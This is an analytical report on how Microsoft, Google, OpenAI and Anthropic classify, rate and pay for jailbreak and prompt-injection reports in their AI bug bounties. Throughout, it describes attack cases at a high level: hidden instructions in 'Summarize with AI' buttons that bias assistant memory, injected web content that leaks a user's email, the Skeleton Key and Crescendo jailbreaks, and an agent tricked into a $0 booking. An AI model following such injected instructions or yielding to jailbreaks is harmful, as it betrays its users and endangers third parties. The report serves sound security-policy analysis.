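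The classification dates from 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* used the term "command injection", and counted an injection as a vulnerability only if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it do a completely different task. Adding irrelevant text to a prompt didn't count. Cases where only the attacker saw the result were out of scope, and Microsoft encouraged researchers to send them to the product's feedback channel like other non-security bugs. The severity of extracting a system prompt depended on how confidential the prompt was, so the current blanket exclusion of system prompt extraction is newer.

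The biggest change affects people who read manipulated output they didn't ask for. In 2023, Microsoft rated an attack as more severe if other users saw the manipulated response or if someone used it to make decisions about them. Now an attack gets the higher rating only if the attacker takes another user's data or performs privileged actions in that user's name. If a stranger's hidden text only makes an assistant give its user bad advice, Microsoft classifies the result as a content-related issue, even though the user is a victim.

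Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies that had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When someone clicked a button, the instructions were meant to make the person's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft warned that this could bias advice on health, finance and security without the user's knowledge. An analyst might call writing to the assistant's memory a privileged action, but a one-off biased summary is harder to fit into the security ratings. In an example from Microsoft (2026), text hidden in a web address makes a summariser describe a news article negatively. The company accepts that this can have "meaningful effects" on a business, although it doesn't directly compromise any system.

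The 2023 rule was better in that it distinguished users who fool their own chatbot from strangers who fool someone else's. The current rule is easier to apply because staff can usually tell whether data left an account, whereas the effect of a slanted summary is a matter of opinion.

Microsoft probably added the content list around September 16, 2025. It updated the bounty's exclusions that day and removed one type of vulnerability to match the classification, according to the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program*. The exclusions now refer to "Content Classifications" by name, and already did before the October 2026 revision. The date is uncertain because Microsoft also changed links and standardised the page's language in December 2025.

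### Why Microsoft doesn't rate jailbreaks as such

Richard Diver explained Microsoft's reasons in a June 2024 post. He argued that the harm from a jailbreak comes from whatever the guardrail was preventing. Because jailbreaks are a technique, he wrote, they "should not have an incident severity of their own", and the rating should depend on the consequence of the whole event.

The argument for rating jailbreaks by their consequences is persuasive, but only up to a point. In an April 2024 post, Microsoft notes that a jailbreak can do anything from making an assistant talk like a pirate to getting detailed instructions for illegal activities. The same prompt might do both, so a fixed rating would be too high for the first or too low for the second, and staff would still have to find out what happened.

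Rating jailbreaks by consequence also accounts for changes in the model. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a jailbreak as narrowing the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. If a model has little knowledge of pathogens, removing its refusals reveals little. The same jailbreak prompt would be more dangerous on a later model with better knowledge of biology.

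Diver's post is less clear about how to judge the consequence. He writes that the severity of a jailbreak's impact depends on the guardrail it circumvents, which would make a jailbreak for weapons advice very serious. But he also writes that harmful content shown to a single user is "an isolated incident" and limited, and that a case becomes more severe if the system takes automated actions or other people can see the output. By this second standard, a private conversation about growing a pathogen is less severe than an insult visible to a whole office.

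The second measure works for insults because their harm depends largely on who reads them. Dangerous instructions can do great harm even if only one person reads them, and that person has a strong reason to keep the conversation private.

### A universal jailbreak before anyone uses it

Microsoft's security ratings depend on what a flaw allows an attacker to do, so Microsoft can rate a flaw before anyone exploits it. It rated CVE-2026-26133 Important, for example, although STAR Labs lists it as "Not Exploited". Security teams routinely rate potential harm this way, so a consequence-based scheme could also register a biology jailbreak before anyone has used the answers to hurt people.

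Microsoft's security ratings for prompt injection cover only harm to another user's data or account, so they leave out harm to the victims of an epidemic. Microsoft could add a row for jailbreaks that let an attacker obtain substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon. This would be consistent with Diver's principle, because severity would still depend on the consequence rather than the technique.

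The content list partly solves the problem. Microsoft judges the answers themselves, so it can investigate a report about biological weapons before anyone has acted on the information. But the list doesn't rank the reports that fall under it. A universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers to many questions and a prompt that produces one borderline answer could both be in scope, and the classification wouldn't show which was more urgent. Depth of response measures how much an answer reveals, and a separate measure would be needed for how many other questions the same prompt works on.

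That breadth is a property of the technique. If developers consider only the reported answer, they may block it and leave the jailbreak working for everything else. Diver's phrase "the consequence of the overall event" could cover every answer a jailbreak makes available, but he doesn't say whether it does.

Leaving the content list unranked is defensible because the probability that someone could turn an answer into a weapon depends on their skills, equipment and intentions, which the report doesn't include. A grade of Critical might suggest more certainty than anyone has. But Microsoft still has to decide which report to read first, and outsiders can't check that decision without a published scale.

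Microsoft has responded to jailbreaks more urgently than its severity ratings would suggest. In tests in April and May 2024, Skeleton Key, a nearly universal jailbreak, worked on seven models from six companies, on subjects that included bioweapons and explosives. Microsoft wrote that Skeleton Key didn't give an attacker access to other users' data or control of the system, but it still told the other developers before publishing and changed the software behind Copilot. It did the same with Crescendo, an earlier family of jailbreaks, which it said defeated content filters without directly threatening users' privacy or the system's security.

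Microsoft's own researchers found both jailbreaks, so they didn't need a severity rating to get their colleagues' attention. An outside researcher with the same finding would have less influence.

### What the Copilot bounty pays for

The bounty for consumer Copilot pays between $100 and $30,000. A complete report of "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, earns up to $8,000 if the flaw is Critical, $4,000 if Important and $1,000 if Moderate. The published ratings for prompt injection have no Moderate row, so the $1,000 award should be rare.

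These are among the lowest amounts on the scale. A Critical code injection can earn $30,000 and a Critical information disclosure $12,000. If a report qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays the highest, so a researcher who uses prompt injection to steal data may earn more if Microsoft accepts the finding as information disclosure. In its title for CVE-2026-26133, Microsoft calls the flaw an information disclosure vulnerability, although it was in the business version of Copilot.

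On October 20, 2026, Microsoft (2026) replaced its levels of report quality with two grades, Complete and Not Complete. The top award for inference manipulation stayed at $8,000, but the lowest award for a Critical flaw, now given for an incomplete report, fell from $2,000 to $800. A complete report needs a "reliable, minimized proof of concept", which is hard to supply when a model's answers vary.

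Microsoft's bounty excludes content-related issues, attacks that leak the system prompt, and prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. A typical jailbreak is excluded as a content-related issue, as a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or as both. Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, so someone who jailbreaks Copilot may first have to work out whether the weakness is in Microsoft's product or the model inside it.

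Researchers can still report harmful content through MSRC's portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the security impact. This is an improvement on the 2023 advice to use product feedback, because the report reaches the organisation that handles vulnerabilities. But these reports typically earn no bounty, and they don't count towards MSRC's Special Mentions, which require at least one submission with a severity rating from Low to Critical. Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* has a separate page for AI safety, which lists one researcher, credited in January 2025.

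GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes a similar distinction for its coding agent. It wants reports to show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository or made changes without the review that the repository requires, not just that someone persuaded it to write something silly in its own workspace.

### The four sample reports

Microsoft's two lists separate the sample reports as follows.

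| Report | Security rating | Treatment as content |
|---|---|---|
| Rude chat | None | Content-related issue, probably out of scope |
| Biology jailbreak | None | In scope if the answers meet the conditions for weapons content, with no severity rating |
| Email leak | Critical, or Important if the user has to click | Not needed |
| Refund | Unclear if the assistant pays, none if it only promises | Possibly a content-related issue if it only promises |

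The security ratings were designed for cases like the email leak. The user's request to read the page probably doesn't lower the rating, because Microsoft describes the image attack as needing no user interaction even when the user has asked for a summary of the page. If the user had to approve the message before the agent sent it, the attack would be rated Important at most. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

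Microsoft gives neither the rude chat nor the biology jailbreak a security rating, and distinguishes them only in its list of harmful content. OWASP's list and NIST's attacker goals can't distinguish them. A researcher who reports the biology jailbreak can expect Microsoft to investigate if the answers are detailed enough, but not to pay a bounty or publish a rating.

The wording of Microsoft's ratings does not cover the refund, because it refers to privileged actions "on behalf of another user", whereas the customer is acting for themselves and the victim is the shop. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a similar real test, in which researchers used a simple prompt injection to make an agent built with Microsoft's tools book a trip for $0. By the reasoning in Diver's post, an automated payment would be more severe than a rude reply. MSRC could also rate the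 flaw under one of Microsoft's older categories for online services, which apply to AI products too. If the fault lies in how the shop set up its own assistant, however, Microsoft may regard it as the shop's to fix. The Copilot bounty excludes vulnerabilities in applications that users create.

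## Google: jailbreaks sent to product feedback instead of the bug bounty

Google, like Microsoft, pays for reports of attacks on other users but not for jailbreaks that only change what a user reads in their own chat. Google asks researchers to report harmful content through the product's feedback function, while Microsoft takes such reports through its security portal.

### The 2023 criteria

Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI on October 26, 2023, after it and other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that July. Richardson and Hansen (2023), two Google vice presidents, wrote in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that AI raised concerns that traditional digital security did not, such as unfair bias and hallucinations. They said Google was therefore reconsidering how to categorise and report bugs, and they hoped that payments would encourage research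 on safety as well as security.

The criteria that Google (2023) published the same day excluded most safety issues. They ruled out "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", with jailbreaks as the example. Google put hallucinations in the same row, so a report of a deliberately bypassed safeguard is out of scope, as is a report of a chatbot giving a wrong date. Google noted that its products already had a dedicated channel for such content issues.

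Google counted prompt injections as in scope if the victim couldn't see them and if they changed the victim's account or assets. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect users. A hidden instruction that makes an assistant delete someone's calendar would qualify, but a user persuading the assistant to insult them would not.

In another row, Google accepted attacks that reliably make a "security control" misclassify something, if an attacker could exploit the mistake. A jailbreak that slips past a classifier for weapons questions closely resembles such an attack. The explicit exclusion of jailbreaks presumably takes priority, but Google didn't explain why only some filters count as security controls.

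Google also excluded harmful uses that are already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is available online. A jailbreak that produces dangerous information nobody has published would not fall under this exclusion, but it would still fail the own-session test.

### The 2025 programme

On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI reports out of its bounty for abuse and into a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) said in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that putting all the rules and rewards in one place would clarify the scope. Two of Google's security engineering managers admitted that the old scope "wasn't always clear" in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

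The programme has eight categories, two for security (S1 and S2) and six for abuse (A1 to A6). The table combines descriptions from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* with the limits listed by Particle News.

| Category | What qualifies | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changing a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
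| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaking sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Planting convincing, lasting web code on a Google site where other users see it | $5,000 |
| Model theft | Extracting a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Getting round access limits to take data | Lower |
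| Unauthorised use | Switching on server features without authorisation | Lower |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently blocking other people's service | Lower |

The top amounts are for flagship products, including Gemini's apps and the AI features in Search. Reporting a rogue action in a standard product, such as AI Studio, earns at most $15,000. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a single payment to $30,000.

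Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports before the new programme began. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, nearly all of it came from that event.

SecurityWeek reports that Google's bug bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Alignment issues are cases where a model doesn't behave as its developer intended. "Prompt injections" here must mean direct ones that affect only the user who enters them, because the programme pays for indirect injections that steal data or change accounts.

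This boundary doesn't appear to have moved in 2026. At the DEF CON security conference in August, Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo presented *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, which described a programme for security vulnerabilities and "specific abuse risks". Their examples were data theft and rogue actions caused by indirect prompt injection.

### Google's reasons

Google says a bounty isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The case for that view has four premises:

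1. A bounty exists to bring in reports of security and abuse problems and to reward the finders promptly.
2. Harmful output calls for long-term safety training across the whole model.
3. In-product feedback records details that safety staff need, such as the user's context and the model version.
4. A model may have an unlimited number of jailbreaks, so a company that paid for them would never finish.

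Google gave the first three arguments in its 2025 announcements. The argument that the number of jailbreaks is unlimited appears in neither the 2023 criteria nor Kotsovinos and Flynn's post, but it would explain why Google doesn't expect to fix jailbreaks one report at a time.

### Bounties for problems without a single fix

Google has paid bounties for abuse problems that have no single fix. As of March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished security vulnerabilities, where a loophole needs fixing, from abuse risks, which are often "inherent to product features". Google usually wants to keep the feature, so the remedy is to protect it against exploitation at scale. It paid up to $13,337 for reports of abuse risks.

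For example, a technique for getting large numbers of fake Google Maps reviews past Google's detection systems qualifies for a reward, but a report that one business has suspicious ratings does not. Google could treat jailbreaks the same way by paying for a universal jailbreak and sending reports of single bad answers to product feedback. Like Maps reviews, a model's knowledge of biology is a feature that its developer wants to keep, and the safeguards exist to prevent its misuse.

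Google could pay a researcher as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak report, even if the repair was slow. It could argue that jailbreaks take longer to fix, because retraining a model takes months while engineers can quickly cap the number of reviews or contact lookups, but developers can also update an input or output classifier without retraining the model behind it.

### What the feedback function records

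Google's point about context is a good one. Models may change often, and a feedback report automatically records the version, which a researcher filling in a form may not know.

However, a bounty form could ask for the same details. Google could also have researchers send feedback first and then cite it in a bounty report. British officials similarly suggest giving each safeguard bypass a unique identifier. Although the need for metadata is a reason to use the feedback function, it doesn't justify withholding payment.

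Feedback about one conversation also doesn't show how widely a jailbreak works. Google directs complaints about hallucinations and copyright to its content channels too, so someone has to pick out the dangerous reports.

An anonymous post on Google Cloud's community forum, *Critical Security Vulnerability in Gemini Models Allowing Complete Bypass of Restrictions*, describes reporting a jailbreak of Gemini, Google's family of models, to the bounty team. Google replied that the problem might be out of scope and recommended product feedback. The writer sent a detailed report that way and had heard nothing by the time of the post. This is one person's unverified account, and Google's staff may have acted on the report without telling the writer.

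### Harm outside the user's session

The own-session rule makes sense when only the user could be affected, but it fails when the output could help the user hurt someone else. Android Authority reports that Aim Intelligence, a South Korean startup, jailbroke Gemini 3 Pro in five minutes and obtained dangerous material on biological and chemical weapons. The researchers were working in their own session, but such material could be used to harm people who have never used Gemini.

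Some categories of Google's AI bounty don't require harm to another user. Someone who steals a model's parameters, or switches on a server feature without authorisation, may harm only Google. In 2023 Google also accepted reports of extracting a system prompt that contained sensitive information, which a user can do in their own session. The programme therefore protects Google and its users, but not members of the public whom a user might attack with a model's answers.

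The abuse rules have a similar gap, because Google assessed impact by privacy violations, financial loss, "other user harm" and the number of users at risk.

Google comes closest to answering this objection by excluding information that is already available elsewhere. That exclusion covers jailbreaks that repeat what is in an encyclopedia, but not one that supplies a missing step in making a weapon. Google can also fairly say that it hasn't dismissed the danger, since it explicitly asks researchers to keep reporting jailbreaks through product feedback. But its reasons for choosing that channel concern how it handles reports, and the own-session rule adds little to them when a jailbreak could harm other people.

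### An unlimited number of jailbreaks

The theoretical result cited in NIST's taxonomy suggests that there will always be more jailbreaks to find. NIST also describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, the taxonomy's first author, that supports the same conclusion. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of what a finite set of rules can prove.

Neither result measures how hard the next jailbreak is to find, and developers can make that much harder. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke every leading model it tested. But jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering. Jailbreaks for the best-protected subjects are therefore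 much rarer than jailbreaks in general, and developers learn more from a report of one.

Google pays for other flaws that it doesn't expect to eliminate. It describes indirect prompt injection as a problem it can't "solve" and then move on from, yet its AI bounty offers up to $20,000 for an injection that leads to a rogue action. In 2025 it paid over $17 million across all its bounties, though it has no prospect of finding every bug.

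The number of reports is a stronger objection to a bounty for all jailbreaks than the number of jailbreaks. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty until 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Its AI bounty stayed open. A bounty for all jailbreaks could attract even more reports, because AI can generate jailbreaks automatically too.

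Google has also tried paying only for more serious flaws. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes how in March it demanded stronger proof for some open-source reports and dropped rewards for certain lesser flaws. Those measures evidently weren't enough, since the pause followed seven months later. For its Chrome browser, Google cut some rewards to a tenth but kept a reward of up to $250,000 for an exploit that breaks through all the browser's defences, SecurityWeek reports. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, describes the overhaul as a shift towards high-impact flaws and notes that the top Android reward rose to $1.5 million.

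A similar rule for jailbreaks could require a single prompt to reach a minimum success rate on a fixed set of dangerous questions. Staff could rerun the prompt automatically and reject most invalid reports before an expert had to read any answers. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, but it offers $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). The unlimited supply of jailbreaks is therefore a good reason to restrict which ones earn a bounty, but not to exclude them all.

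### The four sample reports

Applying the 2025 rules to the sample reports gives the following results, assuming the model or agent in the first three belongs to Google.

| Report | Google's AI bounty | Where the report goes |
|---|---|---|
| Rude chat | Out of scope | Product feedback |
| Biology jailbreak | Out of scope | Product feedback |
| Email leak | In scope as data exfiltration, possibly also as a rogue action | AI bounty |
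| Refund | Out of scope if the shop built the assistant, unclear if Google did | The shop, or Google if the fault is in its product |

The email leak is almost identical to one of Google's own examples, which OODA Loop describes as an injection that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. In a flagship product, the leak could earn up to $15,000 before bonuses. If the unauthorised message also counted as a rogue action, the limit would be $20,000, because Google pays the highest reward for which a report qualifies. Google might not count a leak as exfiltration if the user had approved it, whereas Microsoft would still rate a leak that needed a click as Important.

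How Google would treat the refund case depends first on who runs the assistant. As of March 2025, Google's general bounty rules didn't cover or authorise tests of its cloud customers' applications, so a researcher would need the shop's permission to test its assistant, even if it ran on Google's servers. If Google supplied the assistant and the assistant paid the refund, the researcher could argue that the shop was a victim whose account had been changed. If the assistant only promised a refund, that would be misleading content in the shopper's own session, which Google handles as product feedback.

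Google sends both the rude chat and the biology jailbreak to product feedback, while Microsoft's content list separates them before an investigation begins. Google's safety staff may well treat the biology report as far more urgent once they read it, but neither the 2023 criteria nor the 2025 announcement explains how they would rank it or gives the researcher a deadline for an answer.

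## OpenAI: public bounties that exclude jailbreaks and private ones that seek them

OpenAI, like Google, excludes jailbreaks from its public bounties, but it pays selected researchers to look for some of them through private bounties. It runs a Security Bug Bounty, a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that aren't security vulnerabilities, and a biology bounty for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak for dangerous biology can earn $50,000 in the biology bounty but normally earns nothing in the other two.

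### The Security Bug Bounty

OpenAI opened its security bounty on April 11, 2023, on Bugcrowd, a platform that manages bounties for companies (OpenAI, 2023). Rewards ranged from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes the rules, which excluded "issues related to the content of model prompts and responses" unless they had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify directly.

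According to htxt.co.za, OpenAI's examples of excluded reports included jailbreaks and getting the model to explain how to do bad things, write malicious code, or pretend to be a computer and run code. A chatbot pretending to be a computer can print a convincing list of files that don't exist, so the last kind of report may describe invented output. If the prompt ran real commands on OpenAI's servers, the exception for verifiable impact would presumably apply.

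OpenAI said it excluded model safety issues because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". TechTarget quotes OpenAI as saying that they often need substantial research and a broader approach. OpenAI asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Its argument depends on whether an issue can be directly fixed, whereas Google's own-session rule depends on who is harmed. OpenAI's argument therefore applies equally to a rude poem and to instructions for a weapon.

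The security bounty has grown since then. By March 2026, OpenAI had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and that exceptional ones can earn $100,000 before bonuses.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

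On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for serious risks of abuse or harm, which don't have to qualify as security flaws. Staff from both the safety and security bounties sort the reports and can move them from one programme to the other. The safety bounty covers three areas:

- **Agents.** Text from an outsider hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. OpenAI also accepts reports of its agents taking forbidden actions on its own website at scale, and of other actions with plausible and material harm.
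- **Proprietary information.** A model reveals confidential information related to its reasoning, or a flaw exposes other OpenAI secrets.
- **Account and platform integrity.** Someone gets round controls on automated use, manipulates signals of an account's trustworthiness, or evades a ban.

If a flaw gives users access to features or data beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants the report in the security bounty instead.

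To qualify, a hijacking must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold gives researchers a clear target and allows for variation in a model's answers, but it also excludes some serious attacks. Hidden text that hijacks one agent in five would not qualify, even though on a busy web page it could affect thousands of people.

The safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the maximum, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and include clear steps for dealing with it. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI as saying that the programme exists "to reward for bug fixes" and can't pay for requests for general product improvements.

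OpenAI's public bounties therefore now cover some problems outside security, but they still exclude jailbreaks. The argument that jailbreaks are too hard to fix is harder to defend now that OpenAI pays for reports of problems such as prompt injection, which British officials doubt anyone will ever fully fix.

The rule on proprietary information is another awkward case. Suppose a user persuades a model to reveal private reasoning that OpenAI trained it to keep hidden. The user has bypassed a safeguard in their own session, and the fix might be more training or a better output filter, as it might be for a biology jailbreak. Unlike the biology jailbreak, this one leaks a real secret, but that difference has little to do with whether engineers can fix the flaw.

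### Excluded examples and the case-by-case exception

OpenAI gives two examples of jailbreaks that don't qualify for the safety bounty: one that makes a model use rude language and one that makes it return information "easily findable via search engines". It describes them as bypasses of content policy without a demonstrable effect on safety or abuse.

Both exclusions are reasonable, but neither example resembles a jailbreak that gives detailed help with a pathogen. Such a jailbreak could qualify if OpenAI excluded only bypasses without a demonstrable impact, but OpenAI separately states, more broadly, that jailbreaks are out of scope.

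OpenAI may, however, consider other flaws case by case if they open "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". For example, a researcher might discover that a safety filter ignores text in a certain file format. Making the filter read that format would be a discrete fix. A jailbreak that gradually overcomes the model's refusals over a long conversation would be less likely to meet the second condition.

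The phrase "user harm" also fits some jailbreaks better than others. A jailbreak that gets a model to encourage a distressed user to hurt themselves could harm the user directly. A jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon would mostly endanger other people, so a literal reading would favour reports of the self-harm jailbreak. OpenAI probably didn't intend that ranking, and the exception leaves it free to decide otherwise.

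Requiring a remedy also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because they can show that a prompt works but usually can't see which filter missed it or why. Members of the public don't have the access that Britain's AISI had when it tested GPT-5.6. AISI could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and the exact wording of its policies, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

### The biology bounties

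In private campaigns, OpenAI pays for jailbreaks that its public bounties exclude. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) challenged researchers to find one prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer all ten questions in a test of biological and chemical safety. Researchers had to start from a clean chat, with no earlier messages. The first universal jailbreak to clear the test would earn $25,000, and the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial success.

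Researchers needed OpenAI's approval to take part. OpenAI invited some people it already trusted and considered applications from others with experience in biological or chemical risk, security, or red teaming (attacking a system to test it). Applicants had to describe their track record, submit a 150-word plan and have an existing ChatGPT account. Those it accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

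Later campaigns kept the same basic design.

| Date | Model | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt for ten questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | One prompt for ten questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | One prompt for five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
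| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onward, and GPT-5.5 until July 27 | A universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined biology test | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) made the test harder by adding a condition about moderation. A prompt must get the model to answer without setting off OpenAI's automated checks, so the campaign tests the safeguards around the model as well as the model's own refusals.

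OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) halved the number of questions and dropped the separate prize for using several prompts. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the campaign into an ongoing programme with rolling applications. The higher reward exceeds the usual $30,000 maximum for a critical security flaw in a core product, so OpenAI evidently considers some jailbreaks important, even though it excludes them from its public bounties.

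OpenAI separates safety problems from security vulnerabilities, then divides jailbreaks by hazard. Its biology bounty doesn't reward jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks, although OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as having High capability in both areas under its risk framework. To find cyber jailbreaks before that model's release, OpenAI relied on automated searches, four private testing organisations and AISI. It also allows for private campaigns on other kinds of harm.

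### What OpenAI gets from a private bounty

The $50,000 bounty is probably meant to give OpenAI evidence about a particular safeguard, which would be useful even if jailbreaks can't be fixed one at a time. A successful entry shows that one prompt can defeat the safeguard across a range of dangerous questions, and a serious but unsuccessful attempt gives some reason to think that such prompts are hard to find.

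The prizes fit this explanation. In the first three campaigns, OpenAI reserved the top reward for the first universal jailbreak to pass. A company that mainly wanted to collect many jailbreaks would have offered the same amount for each new one.

OpenAI states much of this reasoning in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It says the goal is to find out whether a reproducible universal jailbreak exists after release, "so that we can learn and rapidly mitigate". The shorter bounty announcements mention only OpenAI's general effort to strengthen safeguards.

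The same system card also undermines the 2023 argument about fixability. It describes a team that "appropriately patches all universal jailbreaks" discovered in the product. The team checks that a jailbreak is reproducible, confirms that the automated systems missed it, and patches those systems. It may also update the tests or ask for the model to be retrained. AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing before release, and OpenAI patched all seven.

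Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The jailbroken model completed 83% of the tasks with blocking turned off, 10% with the safeguards on, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

But OpenAI also calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific attacks, but AISI expected that further testing would reveal similar ones.

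"Fix" can therefore mean stopping a reported jailbreak or making the model resistant to jailbreaks in general. OpenAI can often stop a reported jailbreak but has no known way to make a model resistant to all of them. Its 2023 wording was misleading if "directly fixed" meant stopping reported jailbreaks, and if it meant general resistance, the same objection would exclude prompt injection. OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks made more sense when retraining was the main remedy than it does now that the company also uses separate monitors, which it can patch.

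A filter strict enough to stop a new jailbreak may also block a vaccine researcher's legitimate question, a kind of side effect that ordinary software repairs often don't have. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's stricter cybersecurity safeguards inconvenience harmless users. That inconvenience would be hard to justify for every jailbreak that produces an insult, so there is a good practical case for limiting bounties to serious hazards.

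Stopping one jailbreak can be worthwhile even if another exists. OpenAI expects that someone using ChatGPT agent to cause severe biological harm would need to keep asking it questions for weeks or months. If OpenAI discovers and blocks the jailbreak early in that period, the attacker has to find another and risks a ban while looking. The length of the project also explains the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a prompt that works for only one question would be of limited use.

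OpenAI relies on the bounty to argue that the product is safe enough to release. It accepts that people may discover new universal jailbreaks after launch, but considers the remaining risk small enough. Its reasons are that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that it may ban people who seek dangerous biological information, and that its bounty and patching team should help it respond. Restricting entry to the bounty weakens this argument, because a capable researcher whom OpenAI rejects has less reason to report a discovery.

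The public gets much less evidence than OpenAI does. When OpenAI doubled the reward in July 2026, it didn't say in its announcement whether anyone had won an earlier campaign or how many people had taken part. An unclaimed prize would be reassuring only if many skilled people had tried for it.

Secrecy was already controversial in 2023, when the security bounty barred researchers from publishing what they submitted. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told TechTarget that the public should know about problems a company chooses not to fix. Her criticism is less persuasive for a working biology jailbreak, which could help an attacker as soon as it became public. It is more persuasive for overall results, such as the number of successful entries and how long OpenAI took to stop them, because OpenAI could publish these without revealing any prompts.

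### The four sample reports

If the model or agent in each report belongs to OpenAI, its three channels would treat the reports as follows.

| Report | Security Bug Bounty | Safety Bug Bounty | Biology bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude chat | Out of scope | Out of scope, as a named example | Out of scope |
| Biology jailbreak | Out of scope | Out of scope, with a possible case-by-case exception | In scope for accepted researchers if it passes the test |
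| Email leak | Possible if staff reroute it | In scope if it works at least half the time | Out of scope |
| Refund | Only with a verifiable security impact | Possible if it causes material harm | Out of scope |

The payout for the biology jailbreak is the hardest to predict, because the same prompt could earn $50,000 or nothing. The researcher needs a place in the programme, and the prompt has to work on a model currently in scope and succeed on OpenAI's chosen test. A prompt that works on a different set of dangerous questions may not qualify.

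OpenAI's safety bounty explicitly covers the email leak, which Google and Microsoft treat as a security matter. This classification could affect the payment, since the safety bounty's maximum is a quarter of the security bounty's usual maximum for a critical flaw. To demonstrate the leak, the researcher would have to use their own test account as the victim.

The safety bounty requires a fault in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product, so in the refund case it probably doesn't cover a shop's own badly configured assistant. If OpenAI's own agent paid the refund, the researcher would have a better claim, especially if other customers could repeat the trick. If the assistant only promised the money, that would probably be another excluded content problem.

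## Anthropic and the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty but pays invited researchers to look for universal ones. In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of its new model Claude Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for almost three weeks. The company, the government and outside security experts disagreed about what the report showed. Anthropic has since opened a channel specifically for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks, and has drafted a scale for rating them.

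### Security flaws and model safety issues

Anthropic runs its security bounty on HackerOne, a platform that manages bounties for companies. The policy Anthropic published on May 7, 2026 limits the bounty to vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". It excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Like Google's 2023 criteria, the policy groups deliberately defeated safeguards with accidental chatbot errors. Researchers can email jailbreaks to a separate address, with enough detail for staff to replicate them.

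On the same day, Anthropic closed an older disclosure programme and directed researchers to the bounty. In the older policy, Anthropic (2026) had excluded content issues and "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The current policy no longer excludes adversarial testing by name. However, Anthropic promises a safe harbour only for vulnerability research, so people who test for jailbreaks may still lack legal protection.

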